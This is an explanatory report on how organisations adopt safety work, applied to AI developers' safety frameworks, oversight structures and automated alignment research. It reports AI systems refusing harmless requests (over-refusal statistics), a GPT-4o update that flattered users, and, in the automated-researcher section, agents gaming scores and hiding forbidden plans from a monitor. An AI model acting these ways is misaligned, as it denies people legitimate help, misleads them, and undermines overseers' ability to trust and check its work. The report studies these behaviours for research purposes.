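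A company's response to bad results helps distinguish a real quality programme from a ceremonial one. In a real programme, bad results lead to a repair, a process change or a written decision to accept the risk. In a ceremonial one, they disappear, as Boeing's inspectors alleged, or managers redefine the measure. The number of recorded problems alone can mislead, because a new programme that works will often find more problems at first.

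Staff can prepare for an audit if they know when it will happen. Suppose a team completes its safety checks on 60% of days. If auditors give notice, the team can complete the checks on the day of every visit, so a perfect record is almost no evidence about other days. If auditors make five surprise visits, the team has only about an 8% chance of passing all five. Auditors who must give notice can still learn something about other days by checking old records chosen at random, as long as staff cannot rewrite them.

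Budgets show whether a company made room for the new duty, as Microsoft did when it halted Windows development in 2002. Spending alone is weaker evidence, because measures adopted for show can also be expensive. Meyer and Rowan's examples included prestigious consultants who were hard to justify in terms of the organisation's productivity. Money diverted from work the company wanted to do, such as new features, is stronger evidence than money spent on a report or a conference.

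### AI safety frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001

Several AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, documents that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. A framework is formal structure in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Publishing one makes a developer look responsible, so publication by itself is weak evidence about how the company trains and releases models. The four signs give a more useful set of things to look for:

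| Sign | Points to real adoption | Fits adoption for show |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping work** | A named person outside the training team has delayed a release | The framework promises a review but doesn't say who decides |
| **Bad results** | A failed test leads to changes and then to a new test on fresh cases | The company changes the test or the threshold after seeing the result |
| **Audits** | Outside testers choose what to examine and when | The developer chooses the tests, the dates and what to publish |
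| **Budgets** | Training plans reserve staff, time and computing power for safety tests | Testers get whatever time is left before a fixed launch date |

A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, such as finding that the original test measured the wrong thing. The change is easier to trust when the company makes it before knowing the result, or when somebody without a stake in the launch approves it. Promises about the future also deserve some caution. Meyer and Rowan listed promising reform as one way an organisation can live with a gap between its structure and its work. It may be sensible for a company to leave the most demanding safeguards in its framework for later, since nobody knows yet what they should be, but the company is then asking readers to judge it by a structure that does not exist.

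In 2025, several developers added extra safeguards to new models because of a risk they could not rule out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is the clearest evidence that developers have done more than publish documents. But they still released the models, so these cases do not show whether anyone inside the companies could have stopped a release.

Outside auditors certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. As with ISO 9000, the certificate covers an organisation's management system, not the quality of a particular product. An auditor can check whether a company assigns responsibility for risks, keeps records and follows its own procedures, which helps against symbolic adoption. Certification helps much less against symbolic implementation, because a company can follow its procedures perfectly while its tests miss dangerous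 behaviour. Factories with ISO 9000 certificates also had customers who returned bad parts, a check that AI companies may lack.

The hospital studies suggest that a company that adopts the standard early, to organise work it already wants to do, may adapt it and benefit. A company that adopts it later because customers demand a certificate is more likely to copy the usual documents. Outsiders could look for copying by comparing companies' risk assessments. If a medical firm and a chatbot maker have nearly identical assessments, probably neither has thought much about its own risks.

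Assessors who grade frameworks from the published text may be comparing AI developers where they differ least. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but different actual practices. A grade based on text can show that one company promises more than another. To check whether companies keep their promises, an assessor would need internal records of, for example, which releases safety staff objected to, who overruled them, and how many hours they had for testing before each launch.

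## How measured targets push out unmeasured duties

*Metric displacement* is the loss of unmeasured work when managers judge a team on measured work. It can happen without bad faith, because people who are short of time tend to do the work they get credit for. An AI developer could therefore keep every promise in its safety framework and still make its models less safe, if staff made time for the promised work by dropping work that nobody measures.

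### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In the theory, an employer pays a worker

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary, x is measured performance and α is the bonus for each unit of it. Take a developer who divides her week between new features (t₁ hours), which her company can count, and careful security work (t₂ hours), which it can't. Her measured performance is t₁ plus a random error. She chooses her hours to make this as large as possible:

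αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂)

C represents the tiredness and lost free time that come from her work, and it depends only on her total hours. She also dislikes unpredictable pay, but that doesn't affect how she divides her time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point. Suppose the developer will happily work 30 hours for her salary alone, and that each hour beyond 30 takes $1 more in extra pay to persuade her to work than the one before. Without a bonus, she doesn't mind how she divides the 30 hours, so she does the 20 hours of features and 10 of security that her manager asks for. Once the company pays a bonus for features, an hour of security work is just as tiring but earns nothing extra. She moves all her time to features even if the bonus is small, and a larger bonus only makes her work longer.

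| Bonus per hour of features | Features (tasks compete fully) | Security (tasks compete fully) | Features (tasks compete partly) | Security (tasks compete partly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| $3 | 33 | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| $9 | 39 | 0 | 32 | 4 |
| $15 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The last two columns describe a developer who finds it a relief to switch tasks. For her, each extra hour on one task adds $1 to the cost of the next hour on that task, but only 50 cents to the cost of the next hour on the other task. Her security work shrinks gradually as the bonus rises and disappears when the bonus reaches $15.

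As long as she still does some of both, the best bonus for the company is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what another hour of feature work and another hour of security work are worth to the company. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring an hour on one task makes an hour on the other. r is her dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error, so the best bonus is smaller when the measure is noisy. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, which makes the numerator B₁ − B₂/2. If an hour of security work is worth twice as much as an hour of feature work, the best bonus is zero, even if the company measures feature work perfectly. If one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

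Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a plain salary is best when the tasks compete fully for a worker's effort and the company cannot do without the unmeasured one. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder with a deadline bonus would save time by cutting back on care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't write into a contract.

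The proof assumes that people will do some of the unmeasured work willingly. If the developer would do no security work on salary alone, removing the bonus for features won't produce any. A manager who promotes people for successful launches has in effect set a positive α, even if their pay is fixed.

An employer can also get more effort on a neglected task by reducing the reward for the work that competes with it. Microsoft did something like this in 2002, when it halted normal Windows development for two months, leaving developers no feature work to return to. When it later included security in performance reviews, it instead added a reward for security work.

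### Why the theory favours specialists

Holmstrom and Milgrom then modeled an employer dividing many small tasks between two identical workers. They found that only one worker should be responsible for each task, because two people who share a task both bear the risk of its measurement errors, and the employer has to compensate both. The employer should give all the hardest-to-measure tasks to one worker, with a lighter workload and weaker bonuses, and the easiest-to-measure tasks to the other.

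In the example with full competition, two developers on plain salaries would do 40 hours of features and 20 of security between them. If both had a $9 bonus for features, they would do 78 hours of features and no security. If one had the bonus and did only features, while the other did only security on a plain salary, the company would get 39 hours of features and 30 of security. This is an argument for separate specialists even if they have no special skill. Because the specialist has no bonus for features, the company can reward the other developer strongly without losing the security work.

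The theory assumes that a company can divide work however it likes. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that a company can't always separate quality from output, and that their theory left out cases where doing one task helps with another. A developer avoids a buffer overflow while writing the code, so no specialist can do that for her.

Separation can also waste the knowledge of the people doing the work. Wruck and Jensen (1994), in *Science, Specific Knowledge, and Total Quality Management*, argued that TQM improves productivity partly because it encourages people to create and use "specific knowledge throughout the organization". A specialist who has never worked on a machine or a program has to acquire this knowledge or do without it. For the same reason, Orosz objected to leaving unit tests to Microsoft's separate testers. But Wruck and Jensen thought TQM generally works only if a company changes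 who makes decisions, how it measures performance and what it rewards. Their case for using workers' knowledge therefore depends on solving the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

The example gives a rough limit on how much knowledge a company can lose through separation and still improve security. The specialist does 30 hours of security work and the two salaried developers together do 20, so separation gives more security only if the specialist achieves more than two-thirds as much per hour as a developer.

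Separation is therefore the better choice for work that is hard to measure, can be done apart from building the product and needs little inside knowledge, such as studying new kinds of attack. The line team should keep work that can't be separated from building the product or that requires knowing the product well. A company that can measure quality about as well as output has less need to separate the two kinds of work, because it can reward both.

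### Targets for tests and patches

Many software companies try to measure quality with *test coverage*, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Code that never runs in a test can contain undetected faults, but a test can also run code without checking the result. For example, a test that runs a shop's refund calculation without checking the amount raises coverage but detects only crashes.

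In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random selections of different sizes from the tests the programs' developers had written. They then used a tool to make thousands of copies of each program, each with one small fault, such as a changed constant, and counted how many of the faults each selection caught.

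Coverage correlated with faults caught at least partly because larger selections of tests both ran more code and caught more faults. For Joda Time, a program that handles dates, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.85 overall but about zero among selections with the same number of tests. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still somewhat informative. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one close to the kind that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software, were hardly any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers to use coverage to find untested code, but not to set a fixed level as a target.

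Gopinath and colleagues, however, compared about 200 sets of tests from different open-source projects and found that coverage was correlated with effectiveness. Adding the number of tests did not improve their predictions, though Inozemtseva and Holmes pointed out that coverage and size are so closely related that this is hard to interpret. Inozemtseva and Holmes's own study also did not compare developers who had a coverage target with developers who had none. A target could make coverage a worse measure of effectiveness, because the quickest way to reach it is to write tests that run code and check nothing.

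Security teams often have targets for how fast they close known vulnerabilities. In 2015 the US government gave its agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on systems connected to the internet. The number left open longer than that fell substantially, according to *BOD 19-02*, a later directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That directive cut the limit for critical vulnerabilities to 15 days and set a 30-day limit for those one severity level below (NIST, 2022).

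Agencies could meet these deadlines and still leave attackers a way in. Security Magazine reports 18,359 new vulnerabilities, of which 10,342 were rated critical or high. But CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) put the share that attackers had ever publicly used at 4%, which would be about 730 of the 18,359. Even if all 730 were rated critical or high, attackers would never have used about 93% of the vulnerabilities with those ratings. Some of the exploited vulnerabilities were rated medium or even low, so the deadlines didn't cover them. Half of the exploited vulnerabilities were in use within two days of becoming public, well inside a 15-day limit.

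In November 2021 CISA changed the target, telling agencies to prioritize vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used, though it still accepted severity ratings as part of the work. The new list of these vulnerabilities is a better guide to real danger, but it includes a vulnerability only after somebody has caught an attacker using it. These figures show how far a target can drift from its purpose, but they don't measure how much other security work the agencies gave up to meet it.

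### The flattering GPT-4o update

Metric displacement can also happen inside a model's training, because post-training strengthens whatever earns a higher reward and may weaken a quality that the reward leaves out.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

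OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

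The checks before launch did not catch the problem:

- **Offline tests**, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users try the new version, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- **A test for sycophancy** did not exist among the launch checks. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet built their work into the checks.

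The expert testers had noticed a problem with the update, but they had no metric to weigh against the others and no power to stop the launch. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on their judgment alone. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B tests had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time.

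Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and made-up facts to track progress rather than to block launches. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

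This is the company's own account, but it is more credible than most success stories because it admits a mistake that outsiders could not have traced to its cause. The new rule addresses the right weakness by allowing unmeasured concerns to count. OpenAI did not say who would decide when a tester's unease was serious enough to delay a release. Testers will sometimes be wrong, so whoever decides will be under pressure to trust the numbers again.

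### Refusing too much

Developers can easily count how often a model refuses harmful requests, which makes refusals a tempting target. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure. Developers have the harder goal of building a model that refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

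Safety training commonly pairs harmful requests with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that the model learns to refuse in response to cues in the wording, some of which are harmless in themselves. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, during this training. The probability of a refusal rose for toxic requests, as intended, but also for requests that only seemed toxic, because training affects similar requests in similar ways.

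Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models whose developers publish the weights. These are some of their results on one benchmark:

| Model | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

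Across the 21 models in the audit, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers was −0.03, so knowing a model's rate of one error barely helps predict its rate of the other. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B look like opposite ends of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata-7B did badly on both. The Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment followed one model as training changed it, while the audit compared finished models from developers with different data and methods, so the two results don't contradict each other. The audit results suggest that refusing too much is often avoidable.

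Extra refusals may also bring no safety benefit. On another benchmark, the share of harmless requests that Meta's Llama models refused rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B. Unsafe answers stayed below 0.12% throughout, so there were very few left to prevent. The two models differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say what caused the rise.

Averages can hide which groups a model's errors affect. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the harmful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model tested. A developer with a single target for overall refusals could improve its score without noticing either problem.

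Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI models judge the answers. The judges agreed closely about refusals of harmless requests, but much less about whether an answer was harmful. A developer can therefore measure over-refusal quite reliably and add it to the target. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* did this in effect by taking the harmless cues into account during training, and it reports a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests than earlier methods.

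A second measure helped here because researchers had already written large sets of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy at the April 2025 launch, and no developer can count the deceptions that succeed. Rewarding a model for passing a monitor can backfire if the model learns to evade the monitor. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports giving duties like these to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the model's scores.

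## Who owns a technique: the theory of professional jurisdiction

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer assigns tasks to workers. In practice, occupations also compete for work. The sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) studies this competition and explains why some occupations keep control of a kind of work and others lose it. Safety researchers and a training team can compete in the same way when the researchers teach the team a technique and still want a say in how the team uses it.

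### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott called the link between an occupation and its work its *jurisdiction*. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, explains that an occupation claims jurisdiction over a problem by showing that it can classify the problem, reason about it and act on it. Abbott called these steps diagnosis, inference and treatment, borrowing the terms from medicine. A security specialist might diagnose a crash as a buffer overflow, infer that an attacker could trigger it with an emailed picture, and treat the flaw by changing the code. Occupations press their claims in the workplace, in law and in public opinion, and a group that loses in one may still win in another.

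Abbott argues that abstract knowledge makes an occupation a profession because it lets members take on new problems. When an encryption method fails, someone who understands the mathematics can help design a replacement, while someone who knows only the approved settings has to wait for new ones. Knowledge that fits into a list of rules gives a profession much less protection, since other people can follow the list. A review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, gives library cataloguing as an example. It was once an esoteric skill, but librarians codified it and the work passed to clerical staff.

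Abbott wrote that "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around", so most contests end in a compromise, which he called a settlement. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, applied his list to the question of who may prescribe drugs. Most of the examples below follow theirs, and the pharmacist is an added illustration:

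| Settlement | Who controls what | Example from prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One occupation has the whole task | Only doctors prescribe |
| Subordination | One occupation directs the work of another | Nurses prescribe under a doctor's supervision |
| Division of labour | Each has its own part, and neither directs the other | A doctor diagnoses, and a nurse then chooses the medicine in consultation with the doctor |
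| Intellectual control | One group controls the knowledge and lets others practise | A team of experts writes a protocol, and nurses apply it to patients |
| Advisory control | One occupation may comment on or partly modify what another does | A pharmacist questions a prescription but can't change it |

Abbott also described occupations that divide the clients between them instead of the tasks. He considered advisory control the weakest settlement.

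Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found that nurses could prescribe in seven countries. Nurses seemed to get wider prescribing rights where the main pressure for change was efficiency. Shortages of specialists had a similar effect in factories and at Microsoft. But in most of the seven countries, prescribing remained mainly in doctors' hands.

According to the review of Abbott's book, the theory can show where occupations will clash but not who will win. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, add that Abbott's concept of jurisdiction has no parameters that researchers can test. Any comparison therefore depends partly on judgement about which settlement a group belongs in.

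### Inspectors, testers, security specialists and reliability engineers

With that caution, the occupations in the earlier cases ended up roughly as follows:

| Occupation | Who diagnoses | Who treats | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality specialists in factories | Workers read the control charts, and specialists check the measurements and investigate suppliers | Workers fix special causes, and managers fix common ones | Intellectual control, though inspectors lost most of the sorting |
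| Boeing's inspectors | Inspectors decide whether a job meets the standard | Mechanics | Division of labour, backed by federal rules |
| Microsoft's testers | Developers | Developers | Full control by developers |
| Microsoft's security specialists | Specialists study new attacks and choose the compulsory checks, and developers apply them | Developers | Intellectual control, with a final review |
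| Google's reliability engineers | Monitoring software counts failures against an agreed target | Reliability engineers restore the service, and developers repair the code | Division of labour under a shared rule |

Differences in abstract knowledge explain some of these results. Security specialists study attacks that most developers have never seen, and attackers keep inventing new ones. Microsoft's testers were already programmers, so when the company merged the jobs, it didn't have to teach developers a new body of knowledge.

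But Google's reliability engineers are software engineers too, and they kept their authority. Boeing's inspectors kept theirs even though a mechanic could probably learn what they knew. Both groups, like Microsoft's security specialists, had a say in what counted as a failure and backing that the line team could not withdraw. Federal rules protected the inspectors, Microsoft's chief executive had made the security process compulsory, and Google's managers had signed the error budget policy before anyone wanted to break it, but the testers had no comparable protection.

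Reliability engineers can also return responsibility for emergency calls to careless developers, but testers who refused to test would only have confirmed the suspicion that the company could do without them.

The pattern rests on five cases, and the winners themselves described several of them. Managers' backing may be a result as well as a cause, since they are more likely to protect a group they already consider important. Still, expertise without backing seems to be a poor defence, and the case of Boeing's inspectors suggests that backing can work even when expertise is modest.

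### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, found a case in which a group lost its control by giving up routine tasks to concentrate on difficult ones. Abbott's theory seems to imply that specialists should do this, and sociologists had long observed professionals doing it, often because dirty or menial work lowered their standing.

She studied a large American research university, which she gave the pseudonym Eastern University. After an inspection by the Environmental Protection Agency, the university agreed to set up a formal system for managing safety rules. It planned to move responsibility for compliance from central specialists to the academic departments. The specialists would write down what they knew in manuals and checklists, which generalists in the departments would use to oversee the laboratories. The specialists would stay on as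 trainers and as consultants for unusual problems.

The plan affected two groups equally. Biosafety officers oversaw materials such as viruses and toxins, and health physicists oversaw radioactive ones. Both had legal mandates and similar qualifications, and 71 laboratories had to deal with both. Huising followed the two groups for about two years, spending five days a week with them for the first four months, and conducted 61 formal interviews.

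The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They read scientific journals, assessed research plans and visited each laboratory about once a year. Contractors, other university staff and the laboratories themselves handled waste and spills. The health physicists did all the routine work as well as the expert work. They delivered supplies, collected waste, and checked floors and sinks for contamination at least every two weeks.

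Neither the biosafety officers nor the health physicists would write down what they knew, and scientists grumbled about both groups. But only the complaints about the biosafety officers reached managers, who used them to make the officers codify their procedures. The departments could then manage much of the biosafety work without the officers, while the health physicists kept control of their own work.

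In one case, a lab manager setting up a new institute sat through 90 minutes of biosafety requirements, with no written instructions, and left with a list of 19 things to do. After complaints, the biosafety officers had to write down the procedure, which let later lab managers largely bypass them. At another meeting, staff spent 70 minutes on how to move several laboratories' chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then settled the radioactive part in about five minutes. His group would check, pack and move everything if the scientists stopped work two days before the move.

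Routine visits also taught the health physicists things that were not in the research plans. One with 40 years' experience watched for laboratories that were tense and close to publishing, because people there made mistakes. A biosafety officer, by contrast, told a student the wrong way to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a common problem in the laboratories. The health physicists had built what Huising called *relational authority*, the ability to get people to comply voluntarily.

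The two groups' work differed. Radioactive contamination is usually easier to find than a stray virus, and the biosafety officers were responsible for over 200 laboratories, compared with over 100 for the health physicists. Huising dealt with the difference in workload partly by comparing complaints only from laboratories that both groups covered. The study looked at one university, so it cannot show how often the pattern holds.

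Huising also measured authority, not safety. A health physicist told her that if you fix a problem on the spot, "No one complains, there is no record", and nobody outside the laboratory finds out. That keeps the scientists friendly, but it leaves no written evidence that would help somebody spot the same mistake across laboratories. A specialist who copied the health physicists would do well to visit as they did but record any problems found.

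Specialists can regularly do a share of the routine work where the line team works. Huising's study doesn't imply that they should take back all of it, since there are usually too few of them. Giving up most of the work saves them time, but if they do none of it, they may be left with rules that nobody wants to follow.

### Safety specialists whose methods belong to the training team

A training team that runs reinforcement learning from human feedback already treats the problem of harmful answers. Safety specialists may still diagnose it, for example by deciding what counts as harmful and building tests for it. If the training team has to use those tests, the specialists have something close to intellectual control. If company leaders just consider the results before a launch, the specialists have only advisory control.

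AI safety specialists look more like Microsoft's testers than its security staff in that they often share a machine learning background with the people who train models, so the training team can learn their techniques quickly. But they resemble security staff because new models can fail in ways nobody has seen before, and somebody has to work out what went wrong.

Earlier staff with a similar role struggled to get even advisory control. In *Owning Ethics*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019) studied technology company employees they called "ethics owners". In corporate usage, the owner of a project coordinates it across departments without doing all the work or having sole responsibility for it. Such an owner has a duty but little jurisdiction, because the people who build the product still diagnose and treat most of its problems.

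Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people whose job was to bring ethical principles into the development of AI products. They found that policy, practice and results were decoupled, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. The staff struggled to get their work prioritised over product launches, and their concerns were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke the working relationships they depended on, and people who raised problems took a personal risk.

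Each of these obstacles fits the pattern in the other occupations. Without a metric or an agreed definition of failure, ethics staff could not easily get others to accept their diagnosis of a problem. They had no regulation or signed policy behind them when a launch was due. Reorganisation removed their relational authority, which takes years to build. The interviews describe what ethics staff experienced, and product managers might describe the same events differently. AI safety researchers may not face the same conditions, since some of their tests, such as those for dangerous abilities, produce numbers that managers can use.

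Huising's findings suggest that safety specialists could benefit from taking turns at ordinary work on the training team, such as reading samples of a model's answers, sorting failed runs or checking training examples. They would learn which shortcuts the team takes before a deadline, and the team would have a reason to welcome them. Someone outside the team would still need to make the final decision on a release.

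### Automated researchers

Specialists can also lose a treatment to a tool that can carry it out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has built several such tools. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that reduces a model's safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test.

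They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and obeying harmful requests that a user has disguised. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a small model with openly available weights. The process worked like this:

1. Other agents survey the published research and write a shared summary.
2. Each of the five proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
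3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where the other agents can learn from it. The agents then try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

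(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model is honest in 40% of test cases and training raises that to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 75%, 75% and 0% would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by neglecting one test. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

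On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for checking also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The comparison with people is less clear. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, according to Anthropic. But the people had one attempt and saw no results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck had more chances to raise it. Chen and colleagues do not treat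 this as a direct comparison.

A second experiment gives better evidence of who does the reasoning. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, so at least for these problems, the agents had taken over much of the inference as well as the treatment.

People still did the diagnosis, which meant picking the failures and choosing and checking the tests. When agents worked towards a single test, their improvements did not carry over to others, so a fix's usefulness depended on the choice of tests. The agents also needed watching. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance. Some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers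 acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This brings the method closer to real products, though the early version had already had some safety training. The agents were also working specifically to improve results on those conversations, whereas Anthropic's full training had other aims too.

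The paper's main limit, indicated by "well-characterized" in its title, is that the agents need a test that already measures the failure, and each experiment has to be short. The researchers did not check whether the corrections survive extensive later training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to judge. On such tasks, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving the company confident in an unsafe model.

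In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour. An automated researcher can work on the problem once such a test exists, but somebody had to recognise the problem before the test could be written.

For now, the most secure work for human specialists is finding failures that have no test and writing tests for them. This work may not stay secure, since Chen and colleagues suggest developing tools that forecast unknown failures and build tests from a few examples. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* describes an opposing view, in which expertise exists in working relationships and cannot be written down and removed from its setting. The health physicist who noticed a tense laboratory had that kind of expertise, and no benchmark in Anthropic's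 experiment measured it.

Automated researchers also make it easier for a training team to manage without safety specialists, because the team can run the agents itself. If it chooses the tests as well, it has full control. Chen and colleagues used the computer's operating system to hide a test from the agents. A company could similarly let the training team run the agents while safety specialists keep some tests that the team never sees.

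## How far AI developers have moved safety work into model training

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them on safety teams, published the method behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 as a way to teach a system a goal that nobody could write as a formula. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train its models to follow instructions, first in InstructGPT and then in ChatGPT, and it soon became standard across the industry.

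### Who tests a model and who can stop it

In their safety policies, developers commonly promise to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before safeguards are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. How effective this promise is depends on who decides whether those conditions have been met.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments recommends safeguards for a risky model. Top management decides whether to approve the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches the framework's Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews added since then, one before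 a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and another before public release. OpenAI writes that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but does not commit to bringing every decision to it.

Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says he leads much of the company's safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A co-founder is harder to overrule than a department head, but he also has a lot to gain from the company's success.

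In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi repeats two complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. One is that the 2026 version of the company's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give assurance about risk. The other is that its separate legal compliance framework contains nothing binding about models that only its own staff use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model.

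Google DeepMind's 2025 model card for Gemma 3, a family of models that anyone can download, describes two sets of tests. The training team runs one set during development. Separate staff then run "assurance evaluations" and tell the training team only their general findings, withholding the questions so that the team cannot train the model to pass them. The results go to a Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. This process resembles a factory's final inspection, except that the inspectors also keep the test itself secret from the production team.

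### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has broken up or moved its safety teams several times since 2024, and the company and its critics describe most of the changes differently.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, says Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

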